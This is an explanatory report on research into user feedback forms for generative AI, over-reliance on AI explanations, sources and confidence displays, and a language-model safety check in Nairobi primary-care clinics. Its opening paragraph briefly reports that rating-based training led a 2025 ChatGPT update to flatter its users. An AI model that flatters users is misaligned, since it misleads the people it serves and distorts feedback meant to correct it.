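One of Microsoft's guidelines is to encourage "granular feedback", meaning feedback on particular outputs during normal use. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues argue that this is too vague to build from. For example, Microsoft's guidance warns that users may not understand the feedback options but doesn't suggest clearer wording. Google's guidebook recommends telling users what data the company collects with their feedback and why, but Frik and colleagues found little in it about designing the form itself. A poor form can annoy users and also affect how a model behaves, because companies use ratings to train their models, as OpenAI did before the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

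Frik and colleagues, working with the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no dedicated way to give feedback. They compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Google Search and six eBay features, on 16 dimensions, such as where the form starts, which problems it lists and whether users can withdraw feedback.

Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, carried out a heuristic evaluation of 12 products. They watched recordings of people giving feedback on the web and on a phone. Each employee judged three products against 11 heuristics, including ease of navigation, clear wording and whether the form covers ethical problems. The scale ran from "very well" to "very poorly" with no middle option. Neither the chatbots nor the shopping features rated higher overall.

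The researchers then designed a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users, eight of them mainly buyers and five mainly sellers. In one-hour video calls, each participant imagined that an eBay AI feature had given a bad answer, such as a biased or inaccurate one, and tried to report it while thinking aloud. The researchers changed some wording and screens between sessions.

**Finding the form.** Some existing products hid the feedback button in a menu or showed it only when the user hovered over the output. In the tests, everyone noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons placed below the output, but some missed icons laid over an image. People readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. When the problem was a harmful answer or a technical fault, some instead looked for a way to report it or contact customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs were just for voting.

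Frik and colleagues therefore recommend putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons below the output, with a bold label such as "Share feedback", and a separate "Report a problem" option elsewhere. The users noticed the icons more easily with a label, though some of eBay's experts had liked the simplicity of icons without one.

Some of the options for describing a problem on existing forms, such as "overactive refusal" and "Being lazy", mean little to most people. Every list of options covered output quality, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. The prototype offered eight options and a text box. Most participants liked having both, but most also either weren't sure they could choose more than one option or wrongly assumed they couldn't. Checkboxes made it clearer to some participants that they could choose several, but the researchers recommend large rounded buttons, which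 are easier to tap, with the instruction "Choose all that apply".

Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous. Those who picked "Stereotyping or bias" also picked "Offensive or inappropriate". The researchers recommend reducing three overlapping options to two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This makes the choice easier, but a company could no longer count reports of bias separately from reports of offensive content. Using "biased" in a label also seems inconsistent with their advice to replace the word "bias" with something plainer, such as "unfair".

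Most products gave no indication of what would happen to users' feedback. Some sent the user's vote before showing the privacy notice, and some never confirmed that the feedback had arrived. In the prototype, the chosen thumb filled with colour, and a thank-you message with an "Unsend" link appeared for six seconds. All the participants understood the filled thumb, but many missed the link until the researchers pointed it out. Only two mentioned that eBay might also receive data they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history.

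The recommendations are to put a short privacy notice next to the submit button, confirm that the feedback has arrived, and give users at least a few seconds to withdraw it. Everything after the thumbs-up or thumbs-down should be optional, because people who think they have to write an explanation may leave without voting. One participant saw a drawback: "Sometimes the word optional means you're off the hook".

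### What experts and 13 users can establish

Expert review is quick and good at finding faults visible on the screen, such as jargon, a missing button or a phone version that doesn't match the website. It can't show how many users will have trouble. eBay's experts also watched recordings of someone else using the form, so it is hard to judge whether they would have found the form themselves.

Watching users reveals misunderstandings that experts miss, but a small test can easily overlook a less common problem. If a problem affects a share q of users, the chance that at least one of n testers runs into it is

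1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 13 testers, a problem that affects 20% of users has about a 95% chance of turning up. A problem that affects 2% has only a 23% chance, though 2% of eBay's users could be a great many people. Even if all 13 testers complete a step without trouble, up to about a fifth of users could still fail at it (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

This assumes that the testers resemble everyone else. Frik and colleagues' participants were 36 to 70 years old, lived in the United States, spoke fluent English and already used eBay, so the test provides little evidence about younger people or those with limited English.

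Testing on more people doesn't help if the researchers don't recognise a problem when it appears. Li and colleagues had tried out each version of their descriptions on five people, and blamed that small number for their failure to spot two faulty experiments. But 37% of participants in the main study couldn't tell "might like" from "will like", and a group of five should include at least one such person about 90% of the time. In the trial run, 12% of people across all the experiments failed a check on whether they understood the descriptions as intended. The researchers didn't try to get everyone to pass, so they may have dismissed some useful warnings as careless answers.

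Neither method shows what people will do outside a study. eBay's testers received $50 to imagine a problem and report it. A seller with a bad product description and 40 more items to list might rewrite it without reporting the problem. Some participants also doubted that anyone at eBay would read their feedback, and a usability test can't show whether they were right.

eBay funded the research and employs two of its authors, though the outside researchers ran the user tests. The company plans to use a version of the prototype as its new feedback template. It could then show the old form to a random half of its users and the new one to the rest, and compare how many reports each produces per thousand outputs. It should also count how many of those reports lead to a fix, because a form that is easier to use could simply bring in more complaints that nobody can act on.

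## Experiments on explanations and over-reliance

Almost everyone in Li and colleagues' survey experiments preferred a product that explained what it did. Product teams also need to know whether explanations help users reject wrong outputs, and early experiments on that question were discouraging.

### Why explanations seemed to work

By 2020, several papers had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those papers was much better at the task than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation they haven't read.

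Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

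Some workers had no help. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighting on the words that supported the AI's answer, and for law questions it was a short written argument. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone, and 88% when also shown an explanation. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

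The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the formula for joint accuracy, a went up and r went down. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so the researchers suspect that workers noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less.

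Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below about 89%. Workers then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. This may be because the AI had still classified 18 of the 25 reviews below that threshold in each set correctly, so a worker who became more suspicious of all 25 was more likely to be doubting a correct answer than a wrong one.

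### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that users tend to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and seldom weigh each explanation on its merits. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause.

In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

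In the simple conditions, workers saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Sterz and colleagues also discuss this remedy.

On the meals the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 8% with an immediate explanation and 27% with a forcing step. Forcing people to think therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost with the AI's advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

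Across all the meals, however, the forcing designs scored 57% and the simple ones 56%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have added nearly 5 points overall. The averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%, as some people who stopped to think gave up a right answer.

Workers also rated the forcing designs worse than the simple ones, though the difference was smaller than Buçinca and colleagues suggest. On a five-point scale, the forcing designs scored higher for complexity (2.95 against 2.64). They scored slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers' claim that people dislike the designs that protect them best rests mainly on a correlation. Workers who trusted and liked the system more did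 worse on the meals it got wrong. That would probably happen with any design, because someone who hasn't noticed the AI's errors has little reason to rate it poorly.

The benefit also varied between workers. When the AI was wrong, workers who said they enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% at getting the whole replacement right. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was too small to rule out chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove.

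### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain over-reliance as a choice about effort. A user can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and accepting takes no effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. Bansal's workers needed only about 17 seconds for a review, so the highlighted words couldn't have saved them much time.

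Suppose a worker is solving mazes for 50 cents per correct answer, values their time at 20 cents a minute and knows that the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking always leads to the right exit, it adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents to the expected payment, which is worth 30 seconds of work. Solving a large maze might take two minutes, worth 40 cents, so the worker should accept the AI's answer unchecked. If the AI draws its route on the maze and the worker can follow it in 15 seconds, checking costs 5 cents and is worth doing. The drawn route makes little difference in a small maze that takes ten seconds to solve, because checking is worth doing without it.

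Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that chose the right one 80% of the time. It explained each answer by highlighting a route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50). It made no detectable difference in the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected it to help.

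Over-reliance also depended on how much effort the explanation took to read. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, presumably because they are tedious to follow through a maze. When the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people used that version, so the true rate may not be zero. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

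These results contradicted the idea that explanations can't reduce over-reliance, but a maze is about the most favourable test, because anyone can see where a wrong route runs into a wall. A chatbot's mistaken explanation of a headache may contain no error that a person without medical training would notice.

### Pooling 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The table uses a harder standard, comparing people with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

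| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, though the difference between creative tasks and choosing tasks was significant. About 85% of the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from choosing tasks, so the discouraging average mostly reflects how people do when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer.

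The difference is larger when results are split by whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People working alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds, while people working with the AI were right 69% and 90% of the time. This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, the −0.54 in the table will apply to more products as models become better than their users.

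Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the pooled results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less time on them. In their 2026 update, they found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This exploratory correlation doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because when an AI is better at the task than its users, explanations that merely persuade them to follow it would also improve their results.

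In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think researchers have underestimated explanations by testing them under poor conditions. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but when people had both, the combination did 0.30 better.

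The idea is plausible, since people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which answers were wrong. But the positive figure rests on 24 results and is compatible with zero, and none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback. In Bansal's study, workers learned after every question whether they were right, and explanations still helped no more than a confidence score alone. Feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. Although a programmer may find out within seconds that code doesn't run, a patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers may never know whether the advice was right.

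### Language models that explain every answer

Most of these experiments used systems that highlight words or show a number, whereas a language model normally gives a fluent paragraph of reasons without being asked. That paragraph makes a case for the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the participant ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. People kept their earlier answer in 44 of 47 cases.

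In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant, "Theta", which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

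| Shown with the answer | Users right when Theta was right | Users right when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Bansal's main finding, that explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, therefore still holds for language models. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what explanations were supposed to do.

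The best design depends on how good the model is. Theta was right only half the time, which made catching errors unusually valuable. If the two middle columns stayed the same for a model that is right 90% of the time, users would score 72% with explanations and 69% with sources. (The columns would probably change somewhat, because people trust a better model more.) A company that looked only at the average could then conclude that explanations work, even though users with explanations would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

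Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, the wrong version answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. So visible inconsistencies help, but people still went along with the wrong answer about 70% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the contradictions occurred naturally in only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight inconsistencies, which seems promising because it would make them easier to find, much like the blue line in the maze.

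Newer models also produce a reasoning trace, which is long intermediate text before the answer, and some products show users the trace or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing the trace or summary helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

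| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguing both sides was the only format that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did. In their figures, the summary also did this, though less strongly. The differences are small. Each format was tested on 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the drop in wrong answers accepted from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements in a hundred and could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing both sides in a much larger experiment, so the idea is worth testing again before building a product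 around it.

Participants' helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide to over-reliance. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases, more often than any other format, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it.

The trade-off in Buçinca's experiment also seems to persist. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bo, Wan and Anderson tried several ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. The methods reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

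### Do people open the sources?

Kim and colleagues' result for sources is the most encouraging one for chatbots, but it depends on people using the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they hadn't. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08), so the reasoning about mazes applies here too. Even with a link, the user has to open the page and find the relevant line to check an answer.

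Outside the experiment, people seem to check even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. These people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots in which participants used references most with ChatGPT, but still clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. People can reasonably trust some answers without checking, such as a film's running time.

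Links can mislead people who never open them by making an answer look well supported. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which is a weak test if the source is wrong. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented.

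The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so the experiment shows the effect of good sources. If a product's model invents references, they could increase users' trust without improving accuracy.

### Telling users how sure the model is

The other common remedy is to tell users how likely an answer is to be wrong, using a percentage, a highlighted phrase or wording such as "I'm not sure". In Bansal's experiment, workers who saw the AI's confidence score did better than both the AI and unaided people. Everyone who got help saw a score, so the experiment can't show how much the score contributed. In Buçinca's experiment, a line giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

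A confidence score can help only if it is accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review classifier's scores before showing them, because the raw scores didn't match how often the classifier was right. Palod and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues showing that language models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words, particularly on specialised subjects.

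If a product accurately rates ten answers as 70% likely to be right, about three of them will be wrong, and the user can't tell from the score which three. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores led people to trust the AI more appropriately but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

With language models, wording and placement both matter. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews studies in which verbal expressions of uncertainty changed how much people trusted an answer, how often they agreed with it and how well they did the task. Kim and colleagues interpret the earlier research as showing that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't.

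*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information at different levels of detail in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Perhaps they assumed that every unmarked word was correct. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about relations within the answer also lowered their confidence, but they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, so the markings partly replaced the checking they were meant to prompt.

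## Colour-coded alerts in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians write down their own findings and decisions, and a language model checks the notes for mistakes. The roles were reversed in the experiments on explanations, where people checked a model's answer. Penda's clinicians have the final say, so a correct warning helps the patient only if the clinician acts on it.

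Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and treat patients of all ages. Penda had already added automatic reminders for some common conditions to its medical records. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that these reminders and other quality work raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But each reminder needed its own rules, and patients have far more problems than the rules covered.

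### The first version waited for a click

Penda introduced its language model tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of advice and received a written response. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues report a peak of about 60%. Because clinicians had to request advice, those who were wrong without realising it had no reason to use the tool. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, which Obong’o and colleagues link to overconfidence.

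Clinicians also often consulted the tool without acting on its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had consulted the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. Yet 99.5% of the ratings clinicians gave the tool's answers were a thumbs-up.

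Potentially harmful advice appeared in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians acted on 58% of it, but on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison probably exaggerates any preference for bad advice. The researchers later audited the most serious cases and found that in most of them the model had failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually meant extra work.

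### The second version checks every visit

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a check that runs in the background. The model, GPT-4o, receives the notes without the patient's name, along with instructions about Kenyan guidelines and what Penda's clinics can offer. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
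| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | Serious concern | A pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing |

In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia, then added anaemia to the diagnosis after a red alert pointed it out. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how a yellow alert helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the alert, which was about his heart rate, prompted her to listen to his heart. A specialist then confirmed the defect.

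Penda had to decide when the check should run. If it ran too early, it would flag unfinished notes. Penda first considered running it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that this was too late. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs when the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another part of the screen.

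At first, if a red alert about an earlier section appeared while a clinician was typing, dismissing it counted as leaving the current section. That started another check on the half-written notes, which could produce another red alert. Engineers stopped this loop by making the software ignore clicks that dismissed an alert.

### Setting the alert threshold

The alert threshold is how serious or likely a problem must be before the product interrupts the user. If the threshold is too low, clinicians see so many alerts that they pay less attention to them. This is called alert fatigue, and it is closely related to approval fatigue.

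A more sensitive tool can catch more errors but lead to fewer being fixed if clinicians act on a smaller share of its alerts. Suppose 10 of every 100 visits contain a serious error. With a high threshold, the tool catches 7 of them and raises 5 false alarms, and clinicians act on 80% of the correct alerts, which fixes 5.6 errors. With a lower threshold, it catches 9 but raises 40 false alarms. If clinicians now act on only half of the correct alerts, they fix 4.5 errors.

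Penda set its thresholds by describing each colour in the model's instructions and giving examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, triggered a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which the tool flagged a child's missing blood pressure although Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children.

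Testing led to both the yellow bell and the green tick. The first design had only red pop-ups, so it could not flag a moderate problem without interrupting the clinician. Without the tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was about to appear.

Speed was another reason to choose GPT-4o. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on difficult medical questions but take longer. Penda judged that a quick answer would prevent more errors than a better one that arrived after the clinician had made a decision. Responses slowed when many clinics began using the tool at once. Penda staff noticed only when they watched clinicians at work, and engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds.

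### Fewer errors, after some coaching

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the checks ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. They report on 39,849 visits. (Their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's article gives one group as 20,859 where the paper has 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

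A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. One fewer treatment error for every 14 visits is a large benefit for a cheap tool, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had it.

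The green tick could also falsely reassure clinicians that a treatment was right. When the last check on the treatment was green, the doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether the treatment was wrong.

In February, clinicians with the tool had received initial training but little further encouragement. They made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors and 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it, and both differences could have been due to chance. Penda also tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning the final check on some part of the notes was still red. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were fixing hardly any more problems than those who couldn't.

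Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to explain the tool and coach colleagues. Managers told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicine. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first but then got worse again.

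Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda was also fixing the software during the same weeks. Early on, red alerts didn't always appear on the screen. An infant with low blood oxygen died after the tool generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A company that copied the coaching without making the alerts reliable might benefit much less.

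The study's main weakness is that the doctors graded notes, which the tool also works from. Clinicians could therefore improve their grades by writing more without treating anyone differently. Those with the tool did write more, and their typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the notes, its grades showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' grades. They suggest that the gap may arise because a language model was checking notes written with another language model's help. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

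Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The trial in Nature Medicine

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at all 16 clinics to test whether AI Consult benefits patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

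The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were slightly higher with the tool, at 1.08 times the odds without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, this odds ratio was 0.77, or 23% lower odds with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have cut the odds by almost half, made no difference or raised them slightly.

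The most likely reason for the reversal is that the researchers randomised clinicians, who were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of who treated them, the tool would look worse than it was.

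Two imaginary clinics show how this works:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from clinic A. An adjusted analysis mainly compares patients within the same clinic.

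Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their estimates for the individual clinics fit this account, since 14 of the 16 favoured the tool. Their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, though, which weakens this evidence. The adjusted figure is the better guide, and the researchers had planned to use it, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but didn't mention that slightly more patients had a treatment failure in the group with the tool.

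### Better notes without a detected gain in health

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. When family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

This didn't show up in patients' health partly because few patients had a treatment failure. Most people with a cold recover even if the clinician writes a poor note or prescribes a useless antibiotic. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients. The researchers estimate that a trial looking at hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, would need over 100,000 patients.

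Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. If a clinician catches a child's anaemia, the child may be healthier in six months but feel much the same after 14 days.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The researchers checked several decisions, including prescriptions for malaria and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, and found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. That comparison covers only 315 patients, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But if the tool had greatly improved treatment, at least some of these measures should have improved too.

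One small sign of a change in treatment was that, after adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. The model cost 4 cents per patient, not including the cost of building and maintaining the software. The researchers made this comparison after the trial.

Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of good care. In the 2025 study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Some may have gone elsewhere for an antibiotic after the clinician rightly refused to give them one.

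### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The model's medical knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. That study used written cases that included all the necessary information.

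In the Nairobi trial, the family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from real visits. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. They were neutral about the rest.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged 71.6% of these decisions to be unjustified. Outright refusals can account for at most 23.2 percentage points of that, so in at least 48.4% of all cases the clinician followed some or all of the advice and the reviewers still disapproved. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, the reviewers must usually have thought that the clinician hadn't done enough.

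For example, the alert about the two-year-old's anaemia listed four tasks: reconsider the diagnosis, investigate the cause, consider tests of the child's iron levels and include the anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, which dealt with the main point but left several suggestions undone. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves few clinicians time for four tasks per alert. Penda could limit each red alert to the most important action and move the rest to a yellow one.

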